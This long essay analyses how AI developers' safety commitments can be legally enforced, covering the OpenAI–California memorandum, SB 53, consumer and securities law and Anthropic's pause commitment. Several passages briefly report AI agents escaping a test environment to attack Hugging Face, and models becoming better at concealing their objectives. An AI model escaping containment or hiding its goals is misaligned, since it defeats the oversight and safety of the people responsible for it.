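- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh the stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI put this rule in the company's certificate of incorporation.
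- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company.
- The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and see its papers. The first chair is Zico Kolter.
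- Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

OpenAI also promised to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers, to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and to meet regularly with the attorney general's office.

The first of these terms puts the rule in the certificate, an option that Delaware law left open in *Quickturn*. The rule would therefore bind new directors even if they disagreed with it.

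Several clauses address problems with unsigned commitments. The signatories, a deputy general counsel for OpenAI and a senior assistant attorney general for the state, each confirmed that they had authority to bind their side. Both sides agreed that no other understandings, "oral or otherwise", would count. Under such a clause, the private assurances that Habryka says he received from Anthropic employees would have had no contractual force. The attorney general stated on record that he was relying on what OpenAI had told him, so nobody needs to work out afterwards whether he did.

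Either party can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement has no clause on amendments or successors. Under ordinary contract law, both sides must agree to an amendment. A later attorney general will hold the same rights, because Bonta contracted on behalf of the people of California. The general rules on mergers and asset sales would apply to any successor to OpenAI.

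OpenAI kept more freedom than the termination clause suggests. It must give the state 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights, or a move out of California. The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study the proposal, but it has no veto under the memorandum. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of stock, which its board may give up. OpenAI must also give notice before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period for this.

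It is also unclear how many of the terms impose continuing duties. The parties listed them under the heading "Representations", and some describe only the position on the day of the restructuring. For example, Kolter "will be" the chair when the deal closes, and the nonprofit's existing mission will remain in place "as of" that date. Other terms plainly apply after the closing, including the one under which the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt a release. A court might enforce these continuing terms but treat the others as having no effect after October 2025.

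The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. A judge could order OpenAI to carry out a specific term, such as appointing a director, but would struggle to put a dollar value on the harm to Californians if a safety committee met too rarely. Reversing the restructuring would be even harder once investors had bought shares in the new company. The attorney general reserved all his other rights, including the power to sue OpenAI under the general law.

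### The memorandum's first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, calls it encouraging but points out that the dates and reasons for the delays are not public. Some of the delays may therefore predate the memorandum.

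The committee's role in OpenAI's worst safety failure is also unknown. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes, and found no public sign that the nonprofit employed staff to help its part-time directors oversee the company.

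OpenAI met the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director about seven weeks early. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The foundation linked his appointment to the commitments to the two attorneys general and said their involvement had strengthened its governance.

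In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

The requirement refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit), which could mean that someone already on the board in October 2025 had to leave the company's board. Christiano, a newcomer, would not satisfy that reading. The looser reading, which allows a newcomer, is more natural because the aim was to have a second director without divided duties, and even OpenAI's critics accept it. Only the attorney general could argue for the stricter reading in court.

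Those critics published a campaign document, the *OpenAI Report Card*, around the agreement's first anniversary. The *Report Card* argues that OpenAI was never likely to put its mission ahead of profit. It grants that OpenAI met the minimum requirement on directors, but objects that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. That is a reasonable criticism of the deal but not evidence of a breach, because California asked for only one more independent director. The *Report Card* also claims that the memorandum obliges the foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The memorandum is less specific than that. It requires the company to give the nonprofit the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.

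Outside groups such as the EyesOnOpenAI coalition cannot enforce the memorandum themselves or require Bonta to respond to their concerns. According to a press release from the Economic Security Project, the coalition wrote to him in 2026 asking him to evaluate whether the foundation's structure and its adherence to the agreement gave enough independent oversight.

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the foundation and the company in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply even to companies that have signed no agreement. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and then obstructed his investigation by answering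 subpoenas with blog posts and redacted papers. OpenAI had promised in the signed memorandum to give his office "timely information about its operations", but he apparently still had to issue subpoenas.

OpenAI disputes this account. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

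### Testing agreements with the US government

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In that role, he will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

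The institute announced that it would get access to each company's major new models before and after their release, and would suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. It did not claim any power to delay a release. By the end of that year, the two institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the Biden executive order that had given the institute much of its work. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and redirected it towards national security and American competitiveness. The testing continued. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and said it had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic described similar work with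 the centre the same month.

In this case the government's leadership changed while the developers' leaders stayed. Under Taft's reasoning in the Costa Rican arbitration, the United States was still the same party, but its new officials had different priorities. They could shift the testing towards the risks they cared about without breaking any promise to the public, which had no part in the agreements. The testing continued because both sides still found it useful. If a company had refused access to its next model, the government could have done little except object or use its power as a customer.

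### DeepMind's ethics board

A counterparty can lose its independence, as DeepMind did when Google bought the London laboratory in January 2014. Press reports at the time said that DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board as a condition of the sale. In 2019 Hal Hodson, relying on an unnamed source, reported in *1843* magazine that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the purchase. By his account, the ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks) that DeepMind built.

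The agreement is not public, so Hodson's description remains unconfirmed, and Google did not disclose who sat on the board. If he is right, the founders got much stronger written protections than any safety framework offers. But Google owned DeepMind once the sale closed. A subsidiary can have contractual rights against its parent, but its directors will rarely sue the company that can replace them.

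The founders could have given an outside trustee the right to enforce the agreement before the sale, when Google still needed their consent. Nothing public suggests they did. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's leaders would have had less reason to negotiate if the 2014 agreement had already given them secure control.

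### The White House accord

In September 2026 the leaders of the largest American AI companies signed an accord with the president. They were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The accord was a "joint commitment" and "statement of principles" under which the companies would voluntarily keep "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covered an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

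NDTV Profit described the accord as legally unenforceable and reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Parties can sign an agreement without making it legally enforceable. The standard English example is *Rose and Frank Co v J R Crompton and Bros* (1925), which concerned a deal to distribute carbon paper in America. The firms had signed a statement that their arrangement was an "honourable pledge" and not a legal agreement. When the English manufacturers ended it early, the courts refused to enforce it, although the manufacturers still had to fill the orders they had already accepted. American courts treat agreements similarly when the parties make clear that they do not intend a legal commitment.

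The accord may still have practical force. A chief executive will find it more embarrassing to abandon a pledge signed beside the president and five competitors than a paragraph in a policy document. But this president had consistently opposed slowing AI development, so he was unlikely to put much pressure on a company that cut back its controls. His successor could ignore the accord.

### OpenAI's founding promises

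Musk and Brockman were opponents in court four months before they signed the accord. Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He said its leaders had promised him it would remain a nonprofit working for the public, but no single signed contract contained that promise. When Musk first sued, in February 2024, his lawyers alleged a "Founding Agreement", which they pieced together from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI denied that the agreement existed. Musk withdrew that suit in June and filed another in federal court in August.

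Musk's claims that reached trial in 2026 did not depend on a contract. He alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had taken his money for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. He also claimed *unjust enrichment*, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else, and accused Microsoft, a major investor, of aiding the breach. According to CNN's *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), he wanted more than $130 billion paid back to the nonprofit, Sam Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the restructuring undone.

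OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit, that he had himself pushed for a for-profit arm, and that the mission had not changed. They also argued that he had sued too late. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that he had waited too long. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims.

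Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He is right that the verdict did not settle what OpenAI's founders had promised him. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported one analyst's view that the result still ruled out the worst-case scenario for the company.

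A signed contract would have removed much of the argument about what Musk was owed. It would also have given him longer to sue, since California allows four years for claims on a written contract. His claim might still have been late, because OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, more than four years before he first sued. But a well-drafted contract would at least have made clear whether creating that arm was a breach, and so when the time began to run. As in *Frontier Dispute*, the parties could easily have signed an agreement and didn't, which allows the inference that they wanted to stay flexible. OpenAI's defence did not rely on new leadership, since Altman and Brockman had been there from the start.

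The table compares these arrangements with an ordinary safety framework.

| Arrangement | Counterparty | Power to amend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's safety framework | None | The developer alone | None in contract |
| OpenAI–California memorandum, 2025 | The state, through its attorney general | Both parties together, though OpenAI can make some governance changes after giving notice | A suit in San Francisco; no set penalty |
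| US testing agreements, 2024 | US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Terms not public; the government changed the institute's priorities alone | None announced |
| DeepMind ethics board, 2014 | Google and DeepMind, by Hodson's account | Terms not public; Google controlled both sides after the sale | None known |
| White House accord, 2026 | The president and the other signatories | No company needs permission to stop complying | None in court |
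| OpenAI's founding promises, from 2015 | Musk, by his own account | No agreed procedure | Musk's trust and enrichment claims failed as too late |

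## How law can enforce an unsigned commitment

OpenAI signed its memorandum with California, but nobody outside Anthropic signed the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone asking a court to enforce an unsigned policy has to rely on the rules that protect people who acted on a promise, or the rules against misleading the public and investors. Since January 2026, a California statute has also required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

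### Promissory estoppel

In 1891 John Ricketts gave his granddaughter, Katie Scothorn, a note promising her $2,000 with interest. He told her that none of his other grandchildren worked and that she didn't have to either, so she left her job as a bookkeeper. He died without paying the $2,000, and his executor refused to pay it. Ricketts had asked for nothing in return, so Scothorn had no contract, unlike the nephew in *Hamer v. Sidway*. The Supreme Court of Nebraska made the estate pay anyway in *Ricketts v. Scothorn* (1898), because Ricketts had led her to give up her job and it would have been unfair to let his estate go back on the promise.

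Lawyers now call this rule *promissory estoppel*. In California, the person suing must show a clear promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a man resigned from his job because Greene Music offered him another, but Greene then withdrew the offer. A California appeals court let him claim the wages he would have earned by staying, even though his old employer could have dismissed him at any time.

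Larch's biologist turned down a better-paid job because Larch had announced outside testing, so she could bring a similar claim. She would probably ask for the difference between the two salaries. A court could in principle order Larch to resume the tests, but judges usually limit the remedy to what is needed to treat the person suing fairly, and money would normally be enough.

Courts would have trouble finding the required clear promise in most safety commitments. General Motors obtained tax relief from Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, for its Willow Run car plant, and its managers spoke of keeping jobs there. When the company decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to keep the work at Willow Run. A Michigan appeals court reversed the order in 1993. It held that companies seeking tax relief routinely talk about jobs, and that the township should have recognised such talk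 as salesmanship.

Dario Amodei made a similarly loose statement in November 2026. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A court could hardly enforce that statement, because whether Anthropic must stop depends on what Anthropic believes. xAI's threshold of 50% on the MASK test was much more definite.

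Even a promise with a definite condition can be unenforceable if the company controls how the condition is measured. In the late 1970s, managers at U.S. Steel told workers in Youngstown, Ohio, that their ageing mills would stay open if they became profitable. The workers accepted changes to make the mills more productive, but the company closed the mills. Their union argued that the mills had made a profit, but it left out costs that the company included. In 1980 a federal appeals court accepted the company's calculation and held that the mills had never met the condition. A developer that writes its own capability thresholds and runs its own tests has at least as much control over measurement as U.S. Steel had.

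The person suing must also show that it was reasonable to rely on the promise. Anthropic could point to its revision clause and to the written warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* stresses this warning. A judge would probably give it more weight than any general impression that Anthropic had bound itself. A private assurance from an employee would be a better basis for a claim, provided the employee had authority to give it or Anthropic had made it appear that the employee did.

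Finally, each person must prove their own loss. An engineer who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment, and earned more there than she would have elsewhere, may have good reason to feel misled but has lost no money. The public at large has no claim. Promissory estoppel can therefore compensate a few people for a broken safety commitment, but it is unlikely to keep the commitment in force.

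### Deceptive statements to the public

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. Customers and watchdog groups can complain to the FTC, but only the FTC can sue under section 5.

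The closest precedents concern privacy policies, which companies also write themselves and publish without anyone's signature. Toysmart, an online toy shop, told its customers that it would never share their personal information. It failed in 2000 and tried to sell its customer list to pay its creditors. The FTC sued, and the company agreed to sell the list only with the rest of the business, and only to a buyer in a similar trade that would keep the promise. The promise would have survived a change of ownership under that agreement. Instead, a Disney subsidiary paid to have the list destroyed.

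Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, had promised not to rent out customers' details without their consent. It began renting them out in 2003, then rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that the rentals made the original promise false and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to details collected under the old one. Gateway settled in 2004, giving up the $4,608 it had made, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument. But the agency has since given other companies the same warning about retroactive changes.

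These cases would help most against a developer that leaves a commitment on its website while ignoring it. If a company advertises that an outside laboratory tests every model but has secretly stopped the tests, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive, whoever was chief executive when it was written. An open revision is much harder to challenge, because customers who sign up after the change have not been misled and existing customers can usually cancel. Gateway still held the details it had collected from customers under its old promise, but a developer's customers usually give up nothing comparable in exchange for a safety policy.

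A developer might also argue that its safety policy is not material to consumers, because few people choose a chatbot for its rules on biological weapons. That argument is weaker when the customers are hospitals or banks, which often ask suppliers about safety, or when the developer makes safety part of its brand.

State laws can reach further. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its Asian factories with press releases and letters defending its treatment of workers. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less than political speech. Nike settled the next year. California voters have since limited private suits under these laws to people who have lost money or property, but the state's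 attorney general does not have to show such a loss. Bonta's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack cites the unfair competition law.

A settlement with the FTC can turn a company's public statement into a lasting legal duty. The agency usually settles through a consent order, which often lasts 20 years and which the company cannot change on its own. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over its privacy promises. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had broken the order.

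### Statements to investors

Investors can sue a company over what it said about its safety policies, but only if the statement was false or misleading about something material. They usually also have to show that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that they lost money because the truth came out. For example, a pension fund might sue if the share price fell after a serious accident and it emerged that the company had not been following its own rules.

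Courts often dismiss claims of this kind when they rest on a code of conduct. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly promoted the company's standards of business conduct. He resigned in 2010 after an investigation into his relationship with a contractor found that he had broken them, and the share price fell. A shareholder fund argued that the code had been false. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected the claim because such a code is "inherently aspirational", meaning that it sets standards for behavior and is not a statement that everyone meets them. The judges also worried that the fund's theory could turn any breach of a code into securities fraud, even though public companies have to publish such codes.

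Specific claims about what a company has done are easier to challenge. Massey Energy told investors that its coal mines had a lower accident rate than the industry average. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Shareholders alleged that Massey had reported false accident figures and routinely put production ahead of safety. A federal judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million. By then Alpha Natural Resources had bought Massey, so the new owner paid for statements Massey's previous management had made.

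By analogy, "we are committed to safety" would probably count as aspiration, while "we tested this model for biological risks before release" would be a statement of fact. "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind" is harder to classify because it is more specific than most codes of conduct but describes the future. It is misleading only if, when the company made the statement, it did not intend to pause or already knew it would not.

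These distinctions matter more because Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains a preliminary prospectus, which describes the company to prospective shareholders. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a material error in the final registration statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them. A statutory protection for forward-looking statements also does not apply to initial public offerings.

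The prospectus links Anthropic's legal structure to its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that warnings take up about 94 of its roughly 300 pages. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions "may decline as a result". Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reported that the company promises to keep testing models before release but says it cannot guarantee that its safety measures will succeed.

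An earlier draft openly described the commercial pressures on these measures. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive", said its returns were unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. Anthropic also described frequent, overlapping releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

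These passages describe Anthropic's safety work without promising shareholders that any particular policy will stay in force. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the full filing that Anthropic will not slow its development on its own. He thinks it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will adopt the rest of Amodei's proposal for slower progress only if the industry does too. An investor who later complained that Anthropic had kept releasing models quickly would have to explain why these statements were not enough warning.

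The filing also discloses to investors who could change the company's direction. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally choose a majority of the directors, but the founders will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The founders could therefore outvote the public shareholders even if every public shareholder wanted to keep a safety policy. Mowshowitz reads the terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

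Warnings do not protect a company that describes a problem as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 the same appeals court that had ruled for Hewlett-Packard revived a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had warned of possible privacy failures without disclosing one it had already found. If Anthropic had abandoned a safety practice that its prospectus described as current, a general warning that its measures might fail would probably not protect it. But a successful securities suit would only compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price. It would not compensate people harmed by the model or restore the practice.

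### California's SB 53

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models. He then convened a group of experts, and legislators based a less strict bill, SB 53, on their report. Assembly staff described SB 53 as "very light-touch" because it relied mainly on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these are companies that work on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Larch is too small to qualify.

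*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. The legislature left the content to the company, so a developer could, for instance, satisfy the requirement on thresholds by setting very high ones.

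The words "comply with" make the company's own text a legal duty. The attorney general does not have to find anyone who relied on the framework, show that consumers cared about it or wait for a share price to fall, as the older legal routes could require. The duty falls on the company, so it continues under a new chief executive.

A new leader can still change the framework. The developer must review it at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval or have to give advance notice. The section also sets no standard for the justification, so saying that the tests were too expensive would seem to be enough, if true.

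The honesty requirement comes from a separate ban on misleading statements. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it is carrying out or complying with its framework. A wider ban covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, whether or not they concern the framework. A company that falsely claimed to follow a separate voluntary policy on catastrophic risk could therefore break the law, even though it had no legal duty to follow the policy. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

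The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The sum is small for the companies concerned. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A formal finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt the developer more through lost trust than through penalties.

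Outsiders will rarely know whether a developer skipped an internal test, so SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to maintain an anonymous reporting channel. These protections may matter more to enforcement than the size of the fine.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and publish any material changes with a justification within 30 days. New York allows higher penalties for repeated violations and gives a new office in its Department of Financial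 Services a role in overseeing developers.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", regardless of their own policies. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. A signatory must write a safety framework, follow it, and send it to the EU's AI Office. If it changes the framework, it must record what it changed and why, and give the office the new version within five business days, though the public may see only a summary.

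| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code; other providers must show another adequate way to comply |
| What must it do after changing the framework? | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | Record the change and reasons; give the AI Office the new version within five business days |
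| What limits the change? | No minimum level of safety | No minimum level of safety | The framework must remain at least state of the art, and the Act's own duties still apply |
| Are misleading statements punishable? | Yes, on catastrophic risk and on compliance | Yes, in similar terms | Yes, in answers to the Commission's formal requests |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

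The row on limits matters most for a company with new leaders. In California, a new board could remove a safeguard, publish its reasons and still comply with the law. In Europe, the Commission could object that the company no longer managed its systemic risks adequately, even if it had documented the change perfectly. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, the maximum fine would be about $138 million. It is unclear how strictly the Commission will interpret "state of the art". A signatory can leave the code, but it would still have to meet the Act's duties in some other way.

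### A duty to follow a text that the company can change

When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, it welcomed the law for making sure that developers could not abandon such commitments "quietly". The law does make it hard for a company to drop a commitment in its framework without telling anyone, but the company can still drop it openly.

The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control over them. It sorts model capabilities into tiers and explains how Anthropic protects its models' weights. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that the RSP would reflect what it thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond or differed from the law.

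Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Because the commitment was in the RSP, Anthropic could treat its removal as a change to a voluntary document. California could perhaps have argued that the RSP was also a safety framework under the statute, since it too set out how Anthropic managed catastrophic risks. But winning that argument would have achieved little, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons on the same day, well within the 30 days the law allows.

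Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included both documents in a list of criticisms of Anthropic in autumn 2026. He said that Anthropic was the first company to create a separate, weaker compliance framework, and that this framework contained "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments", meaning the company's own use of its models. The criticism is serious because Anthropic increasingly relies on its models to write its code and do its research. The company warns in its prospectus that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages such risks, but not to commit to any particular limit on internal use.

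Amodei replied to Calvin, defending the RSP changes and the compliance framework. Mowshowitz, who reprints the exchange, summarises that defence as a need for flexibility. Amodei also argued that critics should judge Anthropic on its whole record. He said the company had supported SB 53 when that was politically dangerous and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He said it had also held back its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 while it improved their safeguards against cyberattacks, and he thought it had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

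SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time, provided it explains the change within a month. Anthropic could therefore have put its firmest commitments in its compliance framework and amended them later, even though flexibility is a good reason to keep experimental tests out of a legally binding document. It would then have risked a penalty for breaking a commitment still in force, and that risk makes a commitment legally binding. Amodei's examples of costly decisions are good evidence of how Anthropic behaves under its present leaders, but weaker evidence of what later leaders would do, since they could decide differently without breaking the law.

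SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer can be fined for missing its own standard. A demanding framework therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one. The law partly offsets this by letting the public compare the frameworks, but a company can write a modest one for regulators and make stronger promises in a separate document for its reputation.

Lawmakers could close this gap by writing some of the requirements themselves. Common Dreams reported that on 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory safety thresholds, independent testing and government power to block unsafe models. A developer could not remove a threshold set by law by publishing a new policy. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected that slower development was not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

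Federal legislation could also weaken the existing duties. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to congressional offices in September would have overridden parts of state AI law. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defends the draft as a starting point for discussion. He says Congress should override state safety laws only narrowly and in exchange for a strong national standard. Mowshowitz thinks the draft fell well short of such a standard.

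### Alleged breaches of SB 53

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project made the first prominent allegation of a violation. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It stood by its narrower reading of the framework and did not think the model could act autonomously for long enough to need those safeguards.

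A court would have to interpret a document that the defendant wrote. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading, but they also hesitate to impose penalties where a duty was unclear. Good faith might not protect OpenAI, because the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the bans on misleading statements but not to the duty to comply with the framework.

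In September 2026 the Midas Project made new claims that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, that it would assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign it one of three risk tiers in each category. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

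OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's highest level. It said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. The Midas Project answered that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's recent incidents had made most pressing.

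This allegation depends less on interpretation than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether a published report contains the tiers. SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, so OpenAI could not fully answer the allegation by saying that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. If OpenAI made no loss-of-control assessment, it would have trouble showing that it had followed its framework.

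The Midas Project can publish its analysis but cannot take OpenAI to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalties. No court has ruled on whether a developer broke the law by departing from its own framework. OpenAI could amend its framework to remove the tiers. It would have to publish a justification within 30 days, and the amendment would not excuse any earlier breach.

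## How Anthropic's pause commitment was made and withdrawn

Anthropic's commitment to pause remained in several versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy until the company dropped it in version 3.0, in February 2026. Nine months later, the company announced that it had reached one of the policy's danger thresholds.

### The 2023 wording

The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic would then need much better protection against theft of the model's weights and against "jailbreaks", the tricks users try to get forbidden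 answers.

The commitment to pause followed from this scale. In a passage that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to provide the safeguards for the next level. It had not yet worked out the safeguards for ASL-4 but promised to do so by the time it reached ASL-3, so there would always be another level at which it might have to stop.

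The first version had an emergency exception as well as the revision clause. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments, if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary commercial rival that declined to pause would not have met that condition.

### Version 2 and the change before Claude Opus 4

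Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy on 15 October 2024 and published a review of how well it had followed it. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so they might have underestimated what the models could do. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

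These were small failures, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them. But it also relaxed the schedule it had missed, from a test every three months to one every six.

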